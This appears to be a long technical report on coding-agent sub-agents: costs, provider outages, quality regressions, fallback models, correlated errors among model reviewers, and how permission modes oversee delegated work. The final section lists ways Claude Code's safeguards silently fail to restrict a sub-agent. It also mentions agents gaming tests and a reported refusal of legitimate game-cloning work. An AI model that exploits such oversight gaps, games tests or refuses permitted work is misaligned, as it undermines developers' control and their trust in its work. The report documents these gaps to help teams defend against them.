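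On 3 July 2026, Willison (2026) told Claude Code to choose a suitable cheaper model for each coding task and run it in a sub-agent. Fable, the main model, saved the instruction for later sessions. It assigned substantial coding to Sonnet and trivial edits to Haiku, and handled design and review itself. Willison wrote that the Fable allowance was "shrinking less quickly than before" but gave no figures. In Jain's trials, by contrast, delegating the coding itself had raised costs, though those tasks were much smaller than a working developer's.

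Willison doesn't sell a coding assistant but had a reason to want the method to work, because Anthropic was about to remove Fable from its subscriptions and charge for it by the token. Two days later, Willison (2026) calculated in *sqlite-utils 4.0rc2, mostly written by Claude Fable (for about $149.25)* what one long session would have cost at those prices. The main conversation accounted for $141.02 of the $149.25 total, and five sub-agents accounted for the remaining $8.23. Four of the five also ran on Fable, and Willison regretted not using cheaper models more.

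In August, Willison quoted Drew Breunig's view that Fable's price had made builders start thinking about which work to give to which model. Spending data suggest that Haiku was still getting little of that work. Willison also published figures from the business-spending company Ramp showing that Haiku 4.5 accounted for 1.0 percent of spending on Anthropic's models in July 2026, compared with 28.0 percent for Opus 4.8 and 8.0 percent for Fable 5. These figures cover all kinds of work, and a cheap model's share of spending understates its share of tokens.

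### Why a saving may not reach the bill

Delegent cut costs by 43 to 62 percent in trials where the main agent was instructed to delegate heavily. In Willison's session, even free sub-agents would have saved only 5.5 percent, because the main agent did nearly all the work. The engineer's sessions were similar, with delegated work making up about 6 percent of tokens. Switching existing sub-agents to a cheaper model should therefore save little unless the main agent also delegates more.

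Benchmarks also start each task with an empty conversation, while the engineer's requests inherited a median of 88,400 tokens from earlier ones. Vartziotis and colleagues calculated that starting a new session for every request would have reduced cached reading by 76 percent and their energy estimate by 61 percent. Their token counts imply that the bill would have fallen by only a little over a quarter, assuming that cached text costs a tenth as much as new text, storing text in the cache costs 1.25 times as much and output costs five times as much. That saving is an upper limit, since a new session sometimes has to find information again. Still, a team with long sessions may save more by clearing the conversation between unrelated tasks than by changing its sub-agents' model.

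A real saving can also be hard to see. When repeated runs of one task differ in cost by a factor of two, a 20 percent reduction won't stand out over a few dozen tasks. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that more careful task descriptions can substantially reduce token use on some tasks, so a team that rewrites its prompts while introducing sub-agents won't know which change helped. If the team adds up only the main conversation's log, it will see the drop in that conversation's tokens but count only about a tenth of the tokens the sub-agents used.

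Finally, developers may spend the saving on more work. Willison moved from a $100 to a $200 monthly plan while trying to make the Fable allowance last, and aimed to use all of it before the price change. On a fixed subscription, cheaper sub-agents let a developer do more work for the same bill. When a team pays by the token, the number of agents it runs can matter more than the cost of each task. Pike, in *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, attributes much of the recent concern about costs to coding agents that run in the cloud, where a developer can run more than the few that fit on a laptop.

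## Incidents: when the one model fails, changes or is withdrawn

In the session Willison priced, nearly all the work depended on Fable. A team that works this way has to stop when the model goes down. It also has a problem if the model gets worse, costs more, refuses the work or becomes unavailable in the team's coding tool.

### Outages

The reported number of outages depends on what a tracker counts. Outage.Report's *Is Claude down?* lists 17 Claude incidents in the 12 months to late August 2026, lasting 49 minutes on average and 14 hours in total. StatusGator's *Claude Outage History* counts 95 outages in roughly the first three months of 2026, so it must include much smaller faults. The companies' status reports are more informative about individual incidents.

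| Date in 2026 | What failed for some or all users | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 March | Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | 9 h 46 min |
| 2 June | Codex | 49 min |
| 16 June | All Claude Sonnet and Opus models, then mainly Opus 4.8 | 37 min, then 80 min |
| 21 July | New logins to ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's API platform | 22 min, then 10 min |
| 23 July | ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's API | 6 h 42 min |
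| 3 September | Claude Fable, Mythos and several versions of Opus | 2 h 57 min |
| 22 September | Claude Fable, Mythos and Opus 5 | 80 min |
| 29 September | Anthropic sign-in and new Claude Code sessions | about 1 h |

Network faults caused the two longest incidents. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) describes poor communication between parts of the company's own system. The error rate returned to normal about three hours before Anthropic closed the incident. OpenAI (2026) traced the fault of 23 July to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider. Service recovered after three and a half hours, but the provider's automatic protection against attacks then triggered a second wave of errors.

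Few of these reports give the share of requests that failed. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) is an exception, giving a rate of around 10 percent on 16 June. An agent makes many requests per task. If a task takes 40 requests and each has a 10 percent chance of failing, only 1.5 percent of tasks will finish without an error. If the harness tries each request up to three times, and the failures are independent, about 96 percent of tasks will finish. Retrying is therefore adequate for a partial outage like this one, though not for a total one.

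Sometimes the software around a model fails while the model keeps working. During the login failures of 21 July, the models kept running and people who had already signed in could still use ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2026). On 29 September, many users could not sign in or start a Claude Code session, and Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026) advised those who were signed in not to sign out. Switching to another Claude model would not have helped anyone who was locked out.

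The Codex fault of 2 June was more misleading. According to OpenAI (2026), a component that supports usage limits failed, and Codex rejected requests with the error code for sending too many. A developer who saw that code could reasonably have thought the team had used up its allowance. Codex also depends on other companies' services. On 25 November, a disruption at GitHub, where many teams keep their code, stopped some automated reviews and merges (OpenAI, *Elevated errors with Codex GitHub reviews and pull request merges*).

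### Falls in quality

A drop in quality produces no error message, so it can last much longer than an outage. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) says the company never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) quotes Anthropic's dates for two bugs. The first affected a small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September, and more of them from 29 August. The second affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and the cheaper Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September, and Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) adds Opus 3. A team with a Sonnet main agent and Haiku sub-agents could have had worse answers from both at once. The faults looked at first like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three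 Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

The next well-documented case came from changes to Claude Code itself. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes users reporting very different symptoms, depending on when they worked and which features they used. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three causes:

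- On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. A message in the product explained the change, but most users kept the new default. Anthropic reversed it on 7 April after complaints.
- On 26 March, it introduced a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn. Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier edits, and it became forgetful and repetitive. The fix came on 10 April.
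- On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. It removed the instruction four days later, after a test showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

The second bug also cost users money or used up their allowance. Each request no longer matched the cached text, so the provider had to reprocess more of it. Anthropic believes this is why some people reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

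Anthropic struggled to catch these faults even though it had the most data. The instruction about length had passed several weeks of internal tests. The bug of 26 March had passed human and automated code reviews, and an unrelated experiment then hid it from staff who were trying to reproduce it. When Anthropic later had two models review the faulty change, Opus 4.7 found the bug once it had the relevant repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

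Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude, was unaffected, so the same models worked normally in other harnesses. A team that blamed the model and switched to an older one inside Claude Code could still have had the problem.

### Lost access, new prices and tighter limits

A coding tool that buys its models from another company can lose them for commercial reasons. In June 2025 the code editor Windsurf, which OpenAI was reportedly about to buy, said that Anthropic had sharply reduced its access to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sina's *AI编程商战启动* (2026) reposts a TechCrunch report on the dispute. In August 2026 OpenAI decided to cut off Cursor's access to its models after SpaceX, which also owns the Grok models, bought Cursor, according to iTnews' *OpenAI to cut off AI models for Cursor*. Both tools had become linked to a competitor of their supplier.

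Employers can also withdraw a model. In *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude*, Hale (2026) describes large technology companies trying to rely less on other firms' AI.

Access can also fail for a single account. On 5 June 2026, OpenAI wrongly suspended some accounts. IsDown's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) lists the loss of access at 2.8 hours and the whole incident at about 17 hours. On 2 December, some Anthropic customers who had bought extra credits remained blocked because the credits were slow to arrive. The problem lasted 74 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 2 December 2026* (2026). For about six and a half hours on 6 March, Codex used up allowances faster than it should have, according to IsDown's *Issues with Increased Codex Usage Rate* (2026).

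Deliberate price changes last longer, such as the per-token charge for Fable that Willison was preparing for in July 2026. Subscribers may also have to use the provider's own harness to get the subscription price. Junaid (2026), in *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps*, reproduces a warning that Claude use in a third-party harness counts as extra usage, which Anthropic bills by the token. The post is angry, but the warning is specific. Changing a default can also raise users' costs, as when Claude Code stopped running Explore on Haiku.

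### Requests refused or sent to another model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A developer who paid for Fable 5 would therefore not always get its answer.

This matters especially for security scanning. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview, an earlier model of the same class, because of its hacking ability, and a developer's request to find exploitable flaws in their own code can look much like an attacker's. If safeguards reroute some of a scan's requests to another model, two scans of unchanged code may differ because different models read it. The harness should therefore record which model answered each request.

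A provider can also tighten its rules on what it will help with. Developers complained in autumn 2026 that Claude Code had begun refusing to recreate existing games, even when a client had commissioned the work. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*, quotes a complaint about "a blanket category rule against 'games'". This is the developers' account, and it doesn't show how many requests the rule affected. A studio that does such work would have no use for the service under that rule, however reliable it was.

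### Why sub-agents leave the dependence in place

Sub-agents usually run on the main agent's model, so an outage stops all of them together. Switching to a cheaper model from the same provider is of limited help, because several models can fail at once. The March outage hit both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and on 16 June Haiku 4.5 had errors as well.

Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) shows that Fable and several versions of Opus had errors for up to three hours on 3 September. Sonnet 5, the cheaper model, had trouble for only 22 minutes, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors for Claude Sonnet 5* (2026). But a team with a Fable main agent and Sonnet sub-agents would have gained little from this. The sub-agents could have finished the searches they had already started, but there would have been no main agent to read their reports or begin the next step.

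Putting the sub-agents on another company's model can increase the time lost to outages. Suppose each of two models is down for 14 hours a year, at unrelated times. If every task needs both, work stops for about 28 hours a year. If either model can take over all the work, it stops only when both are down, for (14/8,760)² × 8,760 hours, or about 80 seconds a year. Using two models therefore reduces the time lost only if one can replace the other. A main agent can usually do its own searching when a sub-agent fails. A small model is less able to take over from the main agent, since small models working alone solved few or none of Gu and Lin's long tasks.

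The figure of 80 seconds also depends on the outages being unrelated, which is doubtful. On the morning of 3 September, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed. Outages are common, but it is unusual for all three services to go down together, according to *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026). OpenAI's first fault, which affected Codex, lasted about 34 minutes, all during Anthropic's outage, according to *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026). That overlap is about 25 times what the calculation predicts for a whole year.

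The companies share some infrastructure even though they compete. SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, confirmed an outage at its Memphis computing centre that day and apologised to the partners who use its computers. In June, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had been renting Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre, for $1.25 billion a month. But Anthropic described its fault only as an infrastructure issue, OpenAI blamed a routing error, and nobody has confirmed a common cause. A team choosing a second provider should still ask where that provider's models run.

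### Automatic fallback

With automatic fallback, the harness sends a request to a second model when the first fails. In the simplest version, both models come from the same provider. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) lists Mythos, Fable and Opus 5 as affected on 22 September, so a fallback to Sonnet would probably have worked that day, but it would not have worked during the sign-in failure a week later.

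The team could also reach the same model through another company, since Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI both sell access to Anthropic's models. The model would behave nearly the same, so this option needs the least new testing, and it may avoid faults in Anthropic's own sign-in system or servers. Junaid points out that a Claude subscription does not cover these services, so the team would pay by the token while using them. Switching would not help if Anthropic withdrew the model everywhere.

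Only a different provider's model protects against most of the failures described here, but it is the hardest to switch to. The direct cost of switching is small. The new model has to read the conversation without a cache, which at the worked example's prices costs 74 cents for 372,000 tokens, the average near the end of the engineer's long sessions. Reading it with a cache costs about 4 cents. But the conversation has to fit into the new model's context window, and the new model may be unable to use parts of it, such as the encrypted advice from Anthropic's newest adviser model.

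Starting a new conversation from the code on disk avoids these problems. It helped at first in the stalled sessions that Lyu and colleagues studied, although the model did not change in those sessions. The team would still need to write down what it had decided and why, because the new model would not have access to the old conversation.

Instructions written for one model can fail with another. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, for example, scored close to zero with CodeScout's instructions until Sutawika and colleagues added a reminder to submit an answer. An untested fallback model might therefore give useless answers during an outage.

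The harness also needs a rule for when to switch models. Error codes can be misleading, as on 2 June, and a fall in quality triggers no error. If the harness switches without telling anyone, a developer may accept a weaker model's work as the frontier model's. For a security scan, it seems better to stop and try later than to switch silently, since a report that misses a flaw looks the same as a report on clean code. Automatic fallback is much less risky for a quick search whose results the main agent will check.

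### Fixed versions and regular tests

Many providers let a team request an exact version of a model, so that a new release doesn't change the team's results. This works only until the provider retires that version. The team then has to move to another model and test everything again, by a date the provider sets.

Pinning the model version would not have prevented either of the documented drops in quality. In 2025 the faults were in the systems that ran the models. In 2026 they were in Claude Code, so a team would have needed to pin its version of Claude Code too. Pinning can also preserve bugs, and a team that stayed on a version from early April would have kept the one that Anthropic fixed on 10 April.

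Regular tests on a team's own tasks can detect changes that the provider hasn't noticed or announced, but only if the changes are large. Suppose an agent normally solves 60 percent of tasks. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 50 percent, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, a team needs about 390 independent runs before the fall and 390 after it. Detecting a fall to 57 percent would take about 4,200 runs each time. Sol cost 24 cents per task in Gu and Lin's shorter coding tests. At that price, 390 runs would cost about $94 and 4,200 runs about $1,000.

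Repeating the same tasks reduces the number of runs needed, because some of the variation comes from differences between tasks. Most teams will still find only serious faults this way. A cheaper and perhaps more useful routine is to run a few dozen real tasks on the second model every month. Fifty tasks at Sol's price cost $12, plus the time to review the results. Fifty is too few to rank the models precisely, but enough to find an expired password, a missing tool or instructions that the second model doesn't follow.

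### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. The provider can't withdraw a copy a team already has, raise its price or change how it behaves. If the team rents computing power instead of buying it, several companies may offer the same model, so the team can change hosts without changing the model.

The best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest closed ones. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models on a progress index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The practical gap depends on the work. In the FastContext trials, the earlier Kimi-K2.6, working alone, solved more of the SWE-bench Multilingual tasks than GPT-5.4 but far fewer of the harder SWE-bench Pro tasks. A team with mostly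 routine work could probably continue with a strong open-weight model, but a team that needs the frontier model for its hardest tasks would notice the difference at once.

The strongest open-weight models generally need a server with several expensive processors. Models that fit on one workstation card are much weaker and would be better suited to searches and test runs than to replacing the main agent. A team that runs a model locally is also responsible for keeping it available. A single machine in an office may well be out of service for more than 14 hours a year, and it can be slow, as the small models were in the Delegent trials.

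### The case for staying with one model

If the 14 hours of outages a year occurred at random times, a developer who works 2,000 hours a year would lose only about three hours to them. The figure may be higher in the United States, where several of the longer outages fell during the working day. But even losing all 14 hours could cost less than building and maintaining a second setup, since developers can still write code, review changes or plan during an outage.

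With one model, a team has one set of instructions to test and one pattern of mistakes to learn. It also benefits from the provider's own adjustments. Anthropic spends time before each release optimising Claude Code for the new model, because each behaves slightly differently. A harness that supports every model can't easily do this as thoroughly, and the differences in how Sol and Opus delegate, described earlier, suggest that one instruction won't suit both. (Whether a second company's model makes different mistakes is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

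Every additional provider also receives parts of the team's code, under its own rules on storage and access. Some companies must put each provider through a legal and security review that can take months. These are good reasons to keep the number of providers small, but the long review is also a reason to get a second one approved before it is needed. A team that can wait out a three-hour outage would still need another provider if its access to a model were cut, as Windsurf's was.

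## Experiments on whether different models make the same mistakes

A model from a second company can keep a team working through an outage, but it may not be good at catching the first model's mistakes. If both models overlook the same bugs, a second review adds expense but finds few additional bugs.

### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 percent of the defects in some code. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12 percent. The general formula is

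P(both miss) = p × q + ρ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

The two miss rates are p and q, and p × q is the share of defects both reviewers would miss by chance. The correlation ρ is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both reviewers miss exactly the same defects. The square root is the product of the two standard deviations, which measure how much each reviewer's result varies from defect to defect. Multiplying ρ by this product converts the correlation into a share of defects. In the example the square root is 0.16, so the share both reviewers miss is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12.

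Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of defects, and the first misses 200 out of 1,000. The second would catch 160 of those 200 if the reviewers' misses were independent, but only 80 if their misses had a correlation of 0.5.

### Measuring shared errors

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. Pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third by chance. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

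This measure leaves out how often both models are wrong. It also doesn't apply directly to code review, because there is only one way to miss a bug.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from an older measure called error consistency:

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, and "expected" is what that share would be if their mistakes were independent. If both models are 90 percent accurate, the expected share is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent. If the observed share is 91 percent, k is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. When two models are equally accurate, k equals the ρ in the reviewer formula. Goel and colleagues refined the measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each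 model gives to each option.

Errors can also coincide because some questions are hard for everyone. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, which judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. Kohli then grouped the 1,000 questions by how much human annotators had disagreed about them, and shuffled each model's errors within each group. The shuffling kept the differences in difficulty but broke any other link between the models. The correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty for humans explained little of the overlap.

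A correlation of 0.39 greatly reduces the value of a panel. With a correlation of ρ, n models are equivalent to roughly n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes, which comes to 2.2 for Kohli's nine. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions.

### Whether stronger models err more alike

Both 2025 papers found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. In the 71-model dataset, two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy chose the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often than two average models. Being from the same company added only 2 points. In the larger dataset, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points and being from the same company added nearly 7, so the benefit of changing provider varied between the datasets.

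Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as judges that pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91 to 93 percent accurate on 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Five small open-weight models were less accurate, at 66 percent on average, but their errors were also less correlated, at 0.20. In a comparison of six frontier judges, the errors of judges from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as those of three Gemini models (0.40).

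Some of the 0.56 error correlation may come from wrong labels in the reference data. If 4 percent of the labels were wrong, two models that each made independent mistakes on another 4 percent of pairs would both appear 92 percent accurate, with an error correlation of about 0.48. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10 percent of labels barely changed the correlation among the weaker models, but those models make many more real errors, which would hide the effect.

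### Programs that fail on the same inputs

The evidence from code is less clear. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write solutions to 224 contest problems in five programming languages. To account for each program's quality, they compared the number of tests that two programs both failed with the number expected by chance. If one program fails 4 of 10 tests and another fails 5, the expected number of shared failures is 4 × 5/10, or 2. On average, 66 percent of the program pairs for a problem shared significantly more failures than expected by chance.

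Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models' failures were less alike than the weaker models'. This does not necessarily contradict the other studies, because this study compared only programs that passed some basic tests and failed at least one other test. It measured whether two faulty programs fail on the same inputs, not whether two models fail on the same problems. It also left out the largest frontier models.

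In a simulation of majority voting, several programs ran on the same input and the most common answer won. With five programs, average reliability rose from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from one model, they achieved only 24 percent of the possible gain. The most reliable pair of models reached 97 percent, slightly below the 98 percent that one of the two, GPT-OSS, reached alone.

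Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a well-known 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-launch program. They used coding agents from several companies, which produced 48 programs that passed an initial test, and ran these programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many agents had made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them, as the specification required.

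Voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one very bad program caused more than half of the individual failures, so much of the gain came from outvoting it. Groups of three had no failures 68 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for single programs.

*Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) classified 86,726 faulty programs from seven models and found that the types of error varied strongly between models. A second model may therefore catch some of the first model's characteristic mistakes, even if the two share many others.

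### One model reviewing another's code

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested code review using Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 programming problems of medium or high difficulty. One model wrote a solution, and a reviewer then read it and returned a final program without running any code. The table shows the share of final programs that passed hidden tests, and how many solutions the reviewer fixed and broke.

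| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

Claude's review of GPT-5.5's code produced a net gain of 21 tasks, compared with 15 when GPT-5.5 reviewed its own code, so most of the benefit did not require a second company's model. Opus working alone solved two more tasks than GPT-5.5 with a Claude reviewer, at about half the cost.

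As a reviewer, GPT-5.5 made Claude's code worse. In the examples that Xiang and colleagues read, it tended to discard a working approach and start again, although they didn't count how often this happened. The instructions contributed to the problem by requiring the reviewer to return a whole program even if it found nothing wrong. A reviewer that only reports problems, like the one Cognition uses with Devin, leaves the main agent to decide what to change.

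*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compares starting a fresh conversation with switching models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items in Korean (ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts). Five errors were then planted in each item. The table gives each reviewer's recall and precision, measured against the planted errors.

| Reviewer | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, same conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% |
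| Opus 4.6, new conversation | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| Opus 4.6 as a sub-agent, given the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% |

Starting a new conversation made little difference by itself, which weakens Anthropic's argument for reviewer sub-agents that start with an empty conversation. The sub-agent may have done worse because it saw the original request, but the difference between it and the other new conversation was not statistically significant. On the ten pieces of code, Claude in a new conversation had a better balance of precision and recall than any other company's model. The other companies' models did better on the tutorials.

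In the first run, Claude in a new conversation found 56 of the 150 errors, GPT-5.4 found 64, and both missed the same 65. These counts imply a correlation of about 0.31 between their misses. Together the two models found 57 percent of the errors, compared with 43 percent for two Claude reviews. But two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52 percent, and a test of this size can't reliably distinguish that from 57 percent. The gain over two Claude reviews may therefore have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining different ones.

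The numbers are also rough. Three sets of Claude reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison used only the set that found 56. The scoring program matched findings to planted errors by comparing Korean keywords, but many of Claude's reviews were in English, so it may have missed some of Claude's correct findings.

Neither experiment paired the writer with another model from its own family, such as Sonnet reviewing Opus. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that such a pair can't be independent because the two models share architecture, training data and reward signal. That is reasonable, but Hossain and colleagues found similar correlations within Gemini and across companies, which suggests that using another company's model doesn't guarantee independence either.

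### Second opinions in coding products

Several coding tools can now have a model from another company review the main model's work. GitHub added an experimental reviewer called Rubber Duck to its Copilot command-line assistant. When a Claude model leads the work, GPT-5.4 reviews it at a few points, such as after the plan, after complicated changes and before new tests run. It returns a short list of concerns, and the Claude model revises its work. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with this reviewer closed 74.7 percent of the gap between Sonnet alone and Opus 4.6 alone. On problems that involved at least three files and would normally take more than 70 steps, the pair scored 3.8 percent higher than Sonnet alone.

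In one case, the reviewer found that new code had stopped writing a database entry that three other files still read. But the published results don't show how much of the gain came from using a different company's model, because they include no trial in which Sonnet or Opus did the reviewing.

*Second Opinion*, an add-on for Claude Code from the security company Trail of Bits, requests a review from Codex or from Antigravity, a rival coding tool, and reports the findings without changing the code. *The Star Chamber*, from Mozilla.ai, describes a tool that sends the same code to Claude, GPT and Gemini and sorts the issues by how many of the models reported them. Agreement is a sensible way to decide which issues to read first, but it is weaker evidence when the models' errors are correlated than when they are independent. On Hossain and colleagues' figures for GPT, Claude and Grok as judges,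 three votes were worth about 1.4 independent votes. An issue that only one model reports may also be the most useful, because the others missed it.

### Models' preference for their own output

A model reviewing code might be too lenient with code like its own. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was clearly more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions.

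Kim and colleagues similarly found that judge models overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company. This can happen without the judge recognising a related model's work. A judge that would give the same wrong answer will mark it correct whichever model wrote it, so this leniency persists even if a team hides the author's name.

Much of models' apparent preference for their own code seems to be about style. *Style, Not Self* (2026) asked models to choose between two solutions to short Python problems. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75 percent of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek also chose Haiku's from the same pairs, 63 and 64 percent of the time. When only one solution had a written description of what the function did, Haiku chose that one 84 percent of the time. After the researchers made the solutions' style uniform, Haiku no longer favoured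 its own. DeepSeek preferred the other model's code in every pairing.

### A weaker but different reviewer

The reviewer formula shows how much accuracy a team can give up in one reviewer to get more diverse reviews. In the opening example, two reviewers who each miss 20 percent of defects, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, together miss 12 percent. Replacing the second with a weaker model that misses 40 percent lowers that figure only if the correlation falls below about 0.2. The pair would miss 10 percent of defects at a correlation of 0.1 and nearly 18 percent at 0.5.

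Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation that low, 0.07, between frontier and small open-weight judges on the 400 pairs described earlier. Even so, a vote among six frontier judges and five small ones was 91.5 percent accurate, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second dataset, where the frontier judges were only slightly more accurate than the small ones, the mixed group did best, with 71 percent compared with 68. Weak judges can outvote strong ones. They can't remove a correct finding from a review that pools all the models' findings, but somebody has to deal with their false alarms.

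Stronger reviewers don't consistently raise fewer false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest outside model in Song's test, missed the most errors but had the highest precision. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) found the opposite pattern within one model family. On 150 code changes, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 found more bugs than Sonnet 4.6 (29 percent recall compared with 25) but had lower precision (49 percent compared with 56). One of the three researchers works for VibeOps, which sells a code-review product. A team would do better to test candidate reviewers on its own past bugs than to choose by price or reputation.

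Differences between models can also cause false alarms. In Song's test, about 9 percent of the false alarms from other companies' models seemed to come from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. The most common of these was a claim that a Claude feature or tool did not exist.

Running the code provides evidence that doesn't depend on any model's reading of it, so a reviewer that can run tests may be a better use of money than a third reviewer that only reads the code. But the tests need an independent source, because an agent that misunderstood the circle in the missile specification would probably have written tests with the same mistake, and its program would have passed them.

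## Oversight: what people and monitors can see of delegated work

Tests and reviewers check the finished code but reveal much less about what agents did along the way, such as deleting a branch, sending a file to an outside service or writing code designed to pass a test without solving the problem. A developer can watch a single agent's actions as they happen. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code delegates a task, the main conversation shows the sub-agent's name and a short task description. To see more, the developer has to open the sub-agent's own record.

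### Who approves a sub-agent's actions

Claude Code's permission modes determine which actions need approval. In Manual mode, it asks the developer before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. In acceptEdits mode, it edits files in the working directory without asking. In auto mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, replaces most approval prompts. The bypassPermissions mode removes nearly all checks. In current versions, new sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode.

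A sub-agent inherits the main conversation's permission mode. Its definition file can name another, but Claude Code ignores that setting when the main conversation is in acceptEdits, auto or bypassPermissions mode. A team therefore can't use the file to force manual approval for a risky sub-agent, such as one that deploys software. But the team can add a rule to its general settings that forces a prompt for particular commands. In Manual mode, the file's setting applies and can loosen the rules, for example by letting the sub-agent edit files without asking.

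Limiting a sub-agent's tools works in every mode, but the limits are easy to get wrong:

- A sub-agent without editing tools can still change files if it has a shell. Anthropic's example of a code reviewer is like this.
- Turning on a sub-agent's long-term memory gives it tools for writing and editing files.
- Claude Code ignores a misspelled field in the definition file without reporting an error, so a misspelled restriction has no effect.
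- A team can have a script inspect each command before it runs. If the sub-agent's file belongs to a project folder that the developer hasn't marked as trusted, the sub-agent runs without the script, and only the debug log mentions this.

The simplest safeguard is to ask the sub-agent to break each rule and see whether Claude Code stops it.

### Background work and records

When a background sub-agent needs permission, the prompt appears in the main session with the sub-agent's name. The developer can refuse that one action without stopping the sub-agent. But an answer that lasts for the rest of the session applies to every agent, including the main one. Permission to run any Python script might seem reasonable for a test runner but much less so for an agent that has just read an unfamiliar website.

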